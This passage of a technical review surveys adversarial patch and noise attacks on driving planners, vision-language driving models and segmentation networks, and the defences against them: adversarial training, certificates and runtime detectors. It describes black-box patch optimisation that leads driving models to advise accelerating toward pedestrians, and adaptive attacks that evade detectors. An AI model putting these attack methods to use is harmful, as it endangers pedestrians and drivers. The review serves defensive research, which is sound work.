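For the physical version, the team computed one patch for many scenes and pasted it onto images of nearby vehicles, covering half of each vehicle's bounding box. They report a 100% success rate against all four planners on one driving log, a recording of a single drive. A patch of random texture also reached 100% on two of the planners, in one case while lowering the planner's overall score by only 0.01%. Judging by the reported rates, a whole log apparently counts as a success if the score falls at all, so a single log can only yield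 0% or 100%. The collision rates on that log are all multiples of one twelfth, so DiffusionDrive's increase from 16.7% to 33.3% would be two more collisions in twelve scenes.

The results over all logs are more informative. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
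| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

With the patch, DiffusionDrive had ten times as many collisions as without it, while GTRS-DP's collision rate rose by just over one percentage point. This doesn't show that GTRS-DP is safer, because its plans led to collisions in 9% of scenes even without an attack.

Bouzidi and colleagues scored planned paths on recorded drives, so their test, like the camouflage test, does not show how a car would behave over a whole approach. Other studies have run closed-loop tests of driving models. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) added universal noise to the camera images of two end-to-end models in CARLA and measured emergency braking, among other things. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tried to stop or steer three publicly available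 driving programs. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put patterned T-shirts on simulated pedestrians and checked what the car's model detected and whether the car stopped completely.

A closed-loop score can still hide what matters. *AD²* (2026), which tested three attacks on end-to-end driving, used CARLA's standard driving score:

driving score = route completed (in %) × penalty factor

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, so a car that runs somebody over and completes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway and stays there. When an attack lowers the score, readers therefore need the separate collision counts to tell whether it made the car dangerous or only kept it from finishing the route.

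### Driving models that reason in words

Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model, describe the scene in text and recommend an action rather than produce a label map. Fernandez and colleagues tested three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenarios. In the first, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 kilometres an hour, and a one-square-metre patch hangs on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the second, the car passes a billboard on a motorway with a concrete barrier on its right.

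Without using the models' weights, the team tried small random changes to the patch, queried a model about each version, and adjusted the patch in the direction that brought the answers closer to a chosen sentence. At the crossing, that sentence was a recommendation to accelerate because the road was clear. Each patch took about 6,000 queries. An attacker could send that many to a public copy of a model, but perhaps not to the one inside a car.

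The models gave the attacker's unsafe recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of images with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The patches worked best between 10 and 25 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake. The unsafe recommendations lasted three seconds or more at a time, so requiring the same recommendation across several images would not have filtered them out.

Detecting the pedestrian did not always prevent unsafe advice. Under attack, LeapVAD still mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of images at the crossing but gave the unsafe advice in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. The exact overlap is uncertain because the team counted any description containing words such as "person" or "crossing", which might have included a sentence saying that nobody was crossing. If the finding holds, these models can choose an unsafe action even when the intermediate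 result is correct, much as a conventional car can still act safely after an incorrect one.

Removing the label map removes one target but leaves the camera image open to attack. It may also remove a safeguard. Other software can compare a label map with lidar or with the previous image, while a single score or a sentence of advice gives it less to check.

The threat to actual cars is harder to judge from this test because Fernandez and colleagues counted recommendations, not collisions, and compared the patches with unaltered scenes instead of ordinary advertisements. They also report 8 to 12 images per approach, which is puzzling. At 85 kilometres an hour, a car passes a billboard less than three and a half seconds after it comes into view at 80 metres, which allows only about seven images at half-second intervals. The team's stated next step is to run tests with physical displays on a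 closed course.

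## Training and certifying models against attack

The fifth premise is that defences do not stop the attack. A manufacturer can strengthen the segmentation network itself through adversarial training or certification. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, which can make attacks harder but does not guarantee that they fail. Certification proves that no change to an image within a stated limit can alter a given label, but researchers can still prove this only for very small changes.

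### An attack inside the training loop

For each batch of training images, the program first runs a short attack on the network in its current state. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

min_θ E [ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label map, δ for the noise, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the untargeted attack described earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The program must compute new noise for every batch because each update changes the network. The network learns to resist the kind of change the inner attack makes, which in the studies below is faint noise over the whole image.

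Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) found that segmentation also needs more steps and longer training than image classification. Two attack steps and 50 passes through the data are enough to harden a classifier. The same settings left a UPerNet segmentation network trained on Pascal VOC with 0.1% mIoU at ε = 4. With five steps and 300 passes, it kept 64.8% at ε = 4 and 35.1% at ε = 8, but this training takes about 36 times the computation of 50 ordinary passes.

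Segmentation networks usually start from an encoder pretrained to classify images. Croce and colleagues also reduced the compute needed by starting from an encoder that had been adversarially trained. Fifty training passes were then enough to reach 34.6% at ε = 8, with a sixth of the compute. This excludes the compute used to train the classifier adversarially, but anyone can download one that is already trained. On clean images the network scored 75.2%, slightly below the 77.2% from ordinary training.

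### How the first hardened models failed

Xu, Zhao and Jia published the first thorough attempt to train segmentation models against attack in 2021. Their method, divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), sorts pixels into groups during training and mixes attacked and clean images in equal parts. In 2022, Gu and colleagues showed that their SegPGD attack defeated DDC-AT at ε = 8. They also trained their own model on images attacked with SegPGD during training, and reported that it kept 17.0% mIoU on Pascal VOC after 100 steps of SegPGD.

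The hardened models also did nearly as well as ordinary ones on clean images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found this suspicious because hardening usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images.

Croce and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT model with three attacks of 300 steps each. Together, the attacks reduced its mIoU to 0.1% at ε = 2, compared with 2.2% under SegPGD. They couldn't test Gu's model because it was not public. Halmosi and colleagues therefore trained copies with Gu's code and attacked 22 hardened models, using ten attacks at ε = 8. The table shows mIoU on clean images and under the combined attack. The last network in the table is a UPerNet by Croce and colleagues, and the others are PSPNets.

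| Training | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.3% → 0.0% | 68.9% → 0.0% |
| DDC-AT, half attacked images | 63.9% → 0.0% | 67.5% → 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half attacked images | 59.7% → 0.0% | 51.6% → 0.0% |
| PGD, only attacked images | 32.7% → 16.4% | 24.3% → 5.4% |
| SegPGD, only attacked images | 31.2% → 20.3% | 23.3% → 5.9% |
| PGD, only attacked images, hardened encoder | not tested | 72.1% → 32.8% |

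Every model trained on half clean and half attacked images scored practically zero under attack. Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but halved the clean score on Cityscapes, a large loss for a car that will probably never be attacked. For comparison, a network that labelled six of the 19 classes perfectly and never found the other thirteen would score about 31%.

The model with the hardened encoder largely avoids this drawback and is the best evidence that adversarial training can work for segmentation. Its protection still weakens quickly as ε increases. In Croce and colleagues' own tests, its mIoU was 64.9% at ε = 4, 34.6% at ε = 8 and 5.5% at ε = 12. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, a network of the same design scored 31.7% on clean images and 4.9% at ε = 8.

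DDC-AT helps, but only against extremely faint noise. When Matyasko and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT network for Cityscapes with TsallisPGD, it kept 32.8% mIoU at ε = 0.25, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary PSPNet. At ε = 1, the smallest change an image file can store, the DDC-AT network kept only 2.1%.

### Why testers need several attacks

Testing a network with only one attack can make it look almost immune when it is not, as Halmosi and colleagues' results for a DDC-AT version of DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes show. The network scored 49.6% on clean images, measured by a version of mIoU averaged over images. Dense Adversary Generation, the method by Xie and colleagues, reduced the score to 45.3% with small steps and to 20.8% with larger ones. The strongest single attack reduced it to 0.6%.

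No attack was strongest everywhere. One of Halmosi and colleagues' attacks tended to do best against ordinary networks, and those of Croce and colleagues did best against the most robust ones. The tester therefore runs every attack on every image and keeps the worst result for each image. This is simple for pixel accuracy but harder for mIoU, which depends on all images together. Croce and colleagues start with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then go through the images in random order and switch to another attack wherever that lowers the mIoU. After five to ten rounds, further switches usually don't help.

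Their three attacks differ in the pixels they concentrate on. One ignores pixels that are already wrong. Another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, whose gradient fades as a pixel becomes badly wrong. The third follows from a short piece of algebra:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly. Its average over the classes can't be smaller than the mIoU, so an attacker can push the mIoU down by lowering this average, one image at a time. The attack weights each correctly labelled pixel by 1 divided by the number of pixels of its class in the training data. If there are 30 road pixels for every person pixel, a person pixel counts 30 times as much as a road pixel. An attack that minimises plain accuracy gains little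 from mislabelling people, because they cover so few pixels.

On the hardened UPerNet at ε = 8, mIoU fell to 47.3% under CosPGD, 41.4% under SegPGD, 39.0% under TsallisPGD and 38.4% under the class-weighted attack. Croce and colleagues' three attacks together lowered it to 34.6%, so their older set is still a harder test than TsallisPGD, though it takes three times as many steps. All the attacks in the set use the network's gradients, and Croce and colleagues warn that a defence that makes those gradients useless may appear stronger than it is.

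Some other defences have had less scrutiny. Several teams filter the noise out of an image before the network segments it, but Croce and colleagues note that those teams tested their filters only against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks defeated similar filters for classifiers. Training one network on several tasks at once may also make it more robust. Halmosi and colleagues call this very promising, but it is uncertain how many tasks a network would need and whether the benefit carries over to other datasets.

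### Training with the erosion attack

A method from January 2026 tries to improve the training by improving the inner attack. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* starts with the correctly labelled pixels about which the network is least sure. At step t, the attack includes those with a confidence below

τₜ = 1 − 0.2 × e^(−0.8t)

The threshold starts at 0.8 and rises to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the next three steps. This is meant to change the labels of low-confidence pixels first, which are often near the edges of objects, so that they stop supporting the labels of their higher-confidence neighbours.

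A DeepLabV3 trained with the erosion attack, using seven attack steps per update, scored 50.9% on clean Cityscapes images and 25.4% after 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8. A normally trained DeepLabV3 scored 60.1% on clean images and 1.5% under the same attack. The next best training method in the comparison reached 24.6% under attack, so the erosion attack added only 0.8 points.

The 25.4% is probably too high. The score was 33.1% after ten steps of PGD and was evidently still falling at twenty, whereas Croce and colleagues use 900 steps in total. In the same table, a network trained with SegPGD kept a score of 20.0%, but Halmosi and colleagues reduced the score of their copies of such a network to zero. The erosion method also trains on the sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, which resembles the half-and-half mixture that failed before.

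The evidence is also mixed on whether a more sophisticated attack used during training helps. Croce and colleagues trained with their own improved losses and found no gain over plain cross-entropy. But when Halmosi and colleagues trained only on attacked images, SegPGD gave 20.3% on Cityscapes, compared with 16.4% for PGD.

### Small objects disappear first

A hardened network can keep a respectable mIoU and still miss pedestrians. As the example of the erased pedestrians showed, removing one class out of 19 barely changes the average. Halmosi and colleagues found a second reason the score can be misleading, which applies even to the IoU of a single class.

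The usual method adds up a class's pixels over all images before it computes the IoU, so large objects dominate the score. Suppose one photograph shows a person close up, covering 90,000 pixels, and nine others each show a distant person of 1,000 pixels. An attack erases the nine distant people and leaves the near one. The IoU for persons is then 90,000/99,000, or 0.91. Computing the IoU for each photograph and averaging the ten results gives 0.1.

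Halmosi and colleagues computed both the usual mIoU and an average over images for Croce and colleagues' hardened network on Pascal VOC. The two were close on clean images, at 72.1% and 74.1%, but under attack the usual mIoU was 32.8% and the average over images only 13.2%. The published label maps suggest a reason for this gap. In those examples, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left much of a large bird, so the network had apparently learned to resist attacks on large objects but not on small ones.

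A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so a car whose network had this bias might not recognise him reliably until it was too late to brake. It is uncertain whether the bias occurs in street scenes, because Halmosi and colleagues did not test a network of this type on Cityscapes, and their own Cityscapes networks did not show the same gap.

Pixel accuracy is even more misleading, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation images. The PSPNet trained only on images attacked with SegPGD reached 79% pixel accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on the objects was 38% on clean images and 9% under attack.

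### Certificates from random noise

Every score under attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. A certificate gives a lower limit that no attack of the stated kind can break. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, were the first to obtain certificates for large segmentation networks. Their method, SegCertify, works as follows:

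1. The program makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a colour scale from 0 to 1.
2. The network segments every copy. For each pixel, the program takes the most common label in the first ten copies as its guess and counts how often that label appears in another 100.
3. A statistical test checks whether the true probability of that label under random noise is above a threshold τ, for instance 0.75. If the evidence is too weak, the program abstains and the pixel gets no label.
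4. The labels that remain hold for every perturbation whose total size is at most R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image can change the probability of a label under random noise only by a limited amount. If the label appears in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, no shift within R can bring it below 50%, so it remains the most common label.

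The third step has to account for the number of pixels. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million, so a test with an error rate of 0.1% per pixel could produce about 2,100 false certificates. SegCertify uses a correction that keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.1%. With the simplest such correction, at least 98 of the 100 copies would have to agree on a pixel's label.

The method is practical because it can abstain on individual pixels. If it had to certify the whole map or nothing, a single unstable pixel would prevent certification. Fischer, Baader and Vechev observed that it mostly abstains where several classes meet. The outline of a distant pedestrian makes up a large part of the figure, so the method is likely to abstain on a larger share of the pedestrian's pixels than of a road's.

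On full-size Cityscapes images with a radius of R = 0.17, the certified network labeled 89% of the pixels and reached 88% accuracy and 59% mIoU. An ordinary version of the same network reached 97% and 81%. Part of the loss comes from training on noisy images, which the method needs. Doubling the radius to 0.34 at this resolution reduced the accuracy to 34% and the mIoU to 6%. Certifying one image took 93 seconds, compared with 0.52 seconds for ordinary segmentation.

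*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on the same guarantee. *LocalizedLP*, another successor, uses the fact that distant parts of an image influence a label less, but it needs 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds per image.

### How little a radius of 0.17 allows

The radius limits the whole perturbation at once, unlike ε, which limits each colour value separately. It is the square root of the sum of all squared changes:

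‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ 0.17

On a scale of 0 to 255, the certified radius covers a change of 43 levels to one colour value, or of one level to about 1,900 of the image's 6.3 million values. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a total of about 79, more than 450 times that radius. The noise that Metzen and colleagues used was even larger.

A billboard changes the image by far more than this limit. Turning a single white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of 1.73, ten times the radius. A patch of 200 by 200 pixels that differs from the wall behind it by 50 levels has an L2 distance of about 68. A certificate for small noise therefore gives no information about whether the network would resist a billboard.

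### Certificates against patches

A certificate against an adversarial billboard must hold for any change within a small area of the image. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced what they believe was the first such certificate for semantic segmentation. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, hides parts of the image, reconstructs them, and segments the results. It works with any segmentation network without retraining.

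To detect a patch, the program makes several versions of the image with different parts hidden, chosen so that every possible patch is completely hidden in at least one. If a pixel gets the same label in all versions of the clean image, a patch can't change that label unnoticed, because the label stays the same in any version that hides the patch. To recover the correct label despite a patch, the program uses the most common label across the versions. Suppose there are five versions, and a patch can be visible in at most two. If a pixel gets the same label in all five versions of the clean image, it still gets that label in at least three after the attack, so the majority is unchanged.

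On ADE20K, the method certified an average of 63% of pixels for detecting a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovering from a patch covering 0.5%. These patches are small compared with most in the street tests. The poster that fills 9% of the image at 10 metres shrinks to 1% at 30 metres and to 0.5% at about 42 metres. A car approaching the poster would therefore lose the detection guarantee at 30 metres, which still leaves room to brake at 30 mph.

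Pedestrians are harder to certify than these averages suggest. In a photograph of 1,024 by 512 pixels, a patch of 1% covers about 5,200 pixels, while the pedestrian in the earlier example covers 2,000. Masks that can hide every such patch can also hide him. The reconstruction would then probably show an empty street, so the versions would disagree about his pixels and none of those pixels would be certified. Large surfaces such as road and sky are much easier to certify because enough of them stays visible to guess the rest.

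### Faster certificates and a car's frame rate

In December 2025, a French team found a way to avoid the many noisy copies. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a version of DeepLabV3 in which every layer limits how much a change can grow on its way through. Multiplying the limits of the layers gives a number L for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant. If the image changes by a total of ‖δ‖₂, the scores can't change by more than L × ‖δ‖₂. The smallest perturbation that could change a pixel's label is then at least

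R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The program can calculate this from a single run of the network, and the result is a proof rather than a statistical estimate.

An attacker also has to spread a limited total perturbation across the pixels. Massena and colleagues calculate that he can change several labels only if the sum of their squared radii is no more than the square of the total limit. The program sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and counts how many he could change within that limit. With a limit of 0.17, he could change at most 28,900 pixels that have a radius of 0.001 each (0.17² / 0.001²). This count is deliberately pessimistic, since there may be no real perturbation that changes all those pixels together.

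The table compares the certificates. Its accuracy figures count an abstention as an error, except in the first row, which gives the share of pixels that received a label.

| Method | Permitted change | Guarantee | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full-size Cityscapes | Total of 0.17 | 89% of labels fixed, with 99.9% confidence | 93 s |
| SegCertify, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Total of 0.17 | 84.8% of pixels correct | 63 s |
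| Massena and colleagues, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Total of 0.17 | 77.3% of pixels correct | About 0.1 s |
| Massena and colleagues, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Total of 0.1 | 81.8% of pixels correct | About 0.1 s |
| Demasked Smoothing, detection | Any patch of 1% | 63% of labels can't change unnoticed | Several reconstructions and segmentations |
| Demasked Smoothing, recovery | Any patch of 0.5% | 46% of labels fixed | Several reconstructions and segmentations |

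A car at 30 mph would travel 1.2 kilometres in the 93 seconds it takes to produce one certified label map. Massena and colleagues describe their method as compatible with real-time use, and it is the only one here that comes close. But at 0.1 seconds per image, it processes ten images a second, half the rate that Bär and colleagues consider realistic for a car's camera. Massena's team also measured that speed on images half the size of a Cityscapes frame, using an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. A smaller image or a better implementation might make the method fast enough.

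Massena and colleagues' method is faster, but SegCertify certified more pixels when it used an unrestricted network and enough noisy copies. They acknowledge that it is difficult to match this result with their networks. They also had to leave out standard attention, which has no fixed Lipschitz constant, so their method does not cover models such as SegFormer.

Even if 77.3% of the pixels are guaranteed to stay correct, a pedestrian could be entirely within the other 22.7%. Massena and colleagues' method can instead cap the share of one class's pixels that the network misses, which is closer to what a car needs. They tested this on polyps in images from inside the bowel. With a total limit of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels, and with 0.3, no more than 87%. They did not report such a figure for pedestrians.

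Certificates that are slow to compute can still help a manufacturer compare networks on recorded images before release, but the results hold only for those images. Adversarial training does not slow segmentation, because it changes only the network's weights and not its design.

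## Detecting an attack while the system runs

A manufacturer can also leave the segmentation network unchanged and add a detector, a program that raises an alarm when a label map should not be trusted. A detector does less than a robust network, which would still label a pedestrian correctly under attack. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the map, the detector can only raise an alarm, so its usefulness depends on how the machine responds.

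### After an alarm

A car can ignore a suspect segmentation map and rely on radar, lidar and the objects it was already tracking. It can also slow down or ask the driver to take over. Braking hard at every alarm would be a mistake, because an attacker could then stop the car with any pattern that sets off the detector.

A surveillance camera has an easier choice. It can alert a guard, who will still see the burglar in the live picture.

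After detecting an attack, a ground robot can usually stop. A drone can hover for a while, but it needs a label map it can trust before it lands. Some robots may be able to carry on. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes a defence for π0.5, a vision-language-action model without a label map. When a detector flags an attack, the defence dampens the internal signals linked to it. A pasted picture of a robot gripper cut the robot's success rate to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in a harsher one, and the defence raised these rates to 46.4% and 33.6%. The detector had an advantage, because it had been trained on the same picture. When the suppression ran all the time, without a detector, the robot never succeeded, so a response to an attack can do more harm than the attack.

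### Agreement between overlapping crops

A pixel's label depends on its surroundings, and an attacker usually computes noise for the image as a whole. If the software cuts out part of the image and segments it separately, the noise may lose its effect. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, turned this into a test:

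1. The program picks two random crops of 512 by 512 pixels, shifted against each other by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
2. It segments both and computes the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the area where the crops overlap.
3. It repeats this for K pairs and averages the results. If the average is lower than on clean images, it raises an alarm.

The team tested two networks, DRN and DLA, with noise from two attacks, Dense Adversary Generation and Houdini. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50%. With one pair of crops, the AUC against Houdini was between 92% and 97%, and with five or more pairs it was 100%.

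Xiao and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimised the noise for the whole image and for up to 50 random crops. The AUC stayed close to 100%, probably because the attacker can't prepare for every crop the detector might choose. A simpler check, which blurs the image and looks for changes in the label map, failed against an adaptive attack tailored to it. Its AUC fell to 0% in several cases, meaning that the attacked images scored as more trustworthy than the clean ones.

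However, these attacks were unusually easy to detect. Their targets included a drawing of Hello Kitty, a single colour, and a street without cars, each of which replaced the entire label map. Removing one pedestrian of 2,000 pixels would barely change the agreement between two crops, and Xiao and colleagues did not test such an attack. An attacker who sampled new crops at every step, as EOT does with the position and size of a patch, would probably also be harder to detect.

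The check also takes time. Fifty pairs of crops contain 12.5 times as many pixels as a full Cityscapes image. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, checking fifty pairs would slow ICNet from the 19 images a second that Bär and colleagues measured to about 1.4. Checking five pairs would slow it to about eight.

### Agreement between segmentation and depth

At the outline of a parked car in front of a wall, the colours in the photograph usually change, the label changes from car to building, and the distance jumps. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these shared edges to detect attacks on a network that produces a label map and a depth map from the same image. The detector extracts the edges from the photograph and both maps, and computes a similarity score for each of the three pairs. It raises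 an alarm if at least two scores fall below their thresholds.

The team set the thresholds so that 5% of clean images would cause a false alarm. The table shows the share of images the detector flagged. Here ε is the typical change to a colour value, not the maximum.

| Change to the image | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
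| PGD that also attacks the detector, Cityscapes | 11% | 38% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| PGD, KITTI (another street dataset) | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Random noise, Cityscapes | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The detector is nearly useless against the faintest noise. At ε = 1 it flags 10% of attacked images, compared with 5% of clean ones, yet Matyasko and colleagues' tests showed that such noise is enough to ruin an ordinary network's label map. Klingner and colleagues suggest using the detector for noise above an ε of 4 to 8 and adversarial training for weaker noise. This is plausible because Croce and colleagues' hardened network held up fairly well at ε = 4, but somebody would have to test the two defences together.

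The second row shows the adaptive test, in which the attacker tried to ruin both outputs while keeping their edges consistent with the photograph. The detection rates hardly changed. Klingner and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge can't fool the detector. That conclusion is too strong, because their attacker was trying to cause as much error as possible, which conflicts with keeping the edges in place. An attacker who only wants to remove one pedestrian from the map faces much less of a conflict, since nearly all the edges can stay where they are. The team also expects the method to be weaker against local changes, such as patches, unless it checks each part of the image separately.

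An alarm does not prove an attack, because the detector also flagged almost every image with random noise at ε = 4 (last row). A grainy night-time picture might therefore trigger it too. The check adds almost no computing time, and the whole system ran at 20 images a second.

### Unusually strong activations

Patches tend to cause extreme values inside a network, because a small area has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image. Rossolini and colleagues built a detector for these values, which works as follows:

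1. It reads the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes, at the first layer where the network's parallel branches join.
2. At each position in that layer, it keeps only the largest activation.
3. It subtracts the average for clean images and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It discards every value below the 99.9th percentile for clean images and adds up the rest. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

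The second step greatly reduces the amount of data, so the delay is small. HyperNeuron, an older detector of the same kind, increased computation time by 20% on ICNet and 50% on BiSeNet.

For BiSeNet on the Cityscapes validation images, the scores of clean photographs did not overlap with those of photographs containing a single computed patch, whether the patch covered about 2%, 4% or 9% of the image. Larger patches did more damage and had higher scores.

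The adaptive test used new patches computed against ICNet to cause errors while keeping the activations normal. A weight β between 0 and 1 set the importance of causing errors. With a threshold chosen for β = 0.8, the detector caught the patches with β of 0.8 or more and missed those with lower values. The patches that were hardest to detect did little more damage than random patterns, and more damaging patches were easier to detect. The results for BiSeNet and DDRNet were similar.

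This result is encouraging, but the patches were untargeted and the team measured damage by mIoU, which barely drops when the model overlooks a pedestrian. The test therefore does not show that every patch the detector misses is harmless.

The printed poster was harder to detect because printing weakens a patch's effect on the activations. Rossolini and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold until 1% of clean images caused a false alarm, but the detector still flagged only the published frames taken closest to the poster. In most of the earlier frames the poster had changed few labels, but the detector also missed one in which several areas were visibly mislabelled. When the team painted the poster white in the flagged frames, the scores fell well below the threshold, which shows that the pattern had caused the alarms. An alarm at such close range may come too late for a car to brake.

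### Uncertainty in the label map

Another group tested a detector on both attacks from 2017, the static target and the removal of pedestrians. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used the network's own uncertainty. For each pixel they computed the entropy

E = −(1/log C) × Σ p log p

where C is the number of classes and the sum runs over the probabilities of all classes. E is 0 if the network is certain and 1 if it considers every class equally likely. With 19 classes, a pixel split evenly between road and person has an entropy of about 0.24. Attacked areas often have higher entropy than clean ones.

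Across five networks and many attacks, the detectors classified 89.4% of images correctly on average, using the threshold that worked best in each case. They did well when an attack removed a class, with an AUC between 80% and 100% on DeepLabV3+. Static targets were harder to detect when universal noise produced them than when some other attacks did, because the network labelled large areas of the false scene with confidence. The detectors also performed poorly on strong untargeted noise, for the same reason.

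Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to make the network more confident in the false labels. Metzen and colleagues' attack stops trying to raise the network's confidence in a pixel's false label once it passes 0.75, so raising that limit would be an obvious first step.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The March 2026 study of robot perception by Sharawy and colleagues adds little evidence that detection works. In their tests, a single-step attack reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ from 1.00 to 0.48 at the smallest noise level and to 0.10 at the largest. Because the starting value was 1.00, they probably measured mIoU against the network's own output on clean images. They then trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, to separate clean images from attacked ones.

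Sharawy and colleagues list ten rounds of training for each network. ResNet-18 had a validation accuracy of 0.7 in seven rounds and 1.0 in three. ResNet-50 had 0.7 in nine and 0.3 in one, although they describe it as the better of the two. Accuracies that jump between 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 suggest a very small validation set. In most rounds the average recall was 0.5, which a detector would also get by giving every image the same answer. Sharawy and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor an adaptive test.

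No adaptive test of an attack detector for segmentation appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from object detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. Against ordinary patches, the best defence raised the average score for finding people from 31 to 77 out of 100. Adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, which fits Xiao and colleagues' result with random crops.

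Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that located patches most accurately did not protect the detector best, so a high detection rate is an incomplete measure of safety. One of the strongest defences took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car.

An attacker may not need to know the defence to evade it. *IAP* (2025) presents a barely visible patch for attacking image classifiers, which got past all six patch defences tested. Against one defence, it succeeded every time, while the best older patch succeeded 11.6% of the time.

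### Eighteen false alarms a minute

Rossolini and colleagues' setting for the poster, a false alarm on 1% of clean images, sounds strict. But a camera that records 30 images a second would produce

0.01 × 30 × 60 = 18

false alarms a minute. A braking system can't stop the car at each one. At Klingner and colleagues' 5% and 20 images a second, there would be 60 a minute.

Even the perfect separation on Cityscapes doesn't rule out this problem. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 clean images, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the same calculation as for the model vehicles filmed from above. That would be about 11 false alarms a minute. To show that the rate is low enough, a manufacturer would need to test many hours of driving, including in rain and darkness.

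Attacks are also rare. Suppose a car meets one poster in 10,000 hours of driving, and the detector flags all 60 images that show it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 10.8 million false alarms in the same period, so only about one alarm in 180,000 would be real.

The software can wait for several alarms in a row before responding. Waiting for three delays the response by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in nine hours if false alarms were independent, but they are unlikely to be. Low sun or a strange advertisement stays in view for many images and may trigger the detector in all of them. Such runs of false alarms are tolerable if the response is mild, such as giving more weight to the lidar for a few seconds.

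### Checks for fixed cameras

A fixed camera's software can also compare each image with earlier ones. No published study appears to have tested this against a static target, but the attack has an obvious weakness. Universal noise is the same in every image, so it disappears when the software subtracts one image from the next:

(xₜ + Ξ) − (xₜ₋₁ + Ξ) = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

Compression and clipping at the darkest and brightest values make this inexact, but a person walking through the shop changes thousands of pixels by far more than the resulting error. A simple motion detector would therefore detect the burglar even if the network labels the room as empty. The software could raise an alarm when a large area of the picture moves but its labels stay the same. This might also expose an attack with a dynamic target, since the hidden person would be a moving region labelled as floor. Shadows and headlights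 would cause false alarms.

Checking only whether the label map has stayed the same for too long is less reliable, because an unchanging map is normal in a closed shop at night, where a static target works best. An attack also might not freeze the whole map, because Metzen and colleagues' noise left a few per cent of the pixels with other labels.

Neither check would detect an attacker who replays old footage, because the picture and the map would agree. The owner could have a guard walk past the camera at irregular times and confirm that the software reports a person. This test would reveal both replayed footage and a static target.

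## Known incidents and the security duties of manufacturers

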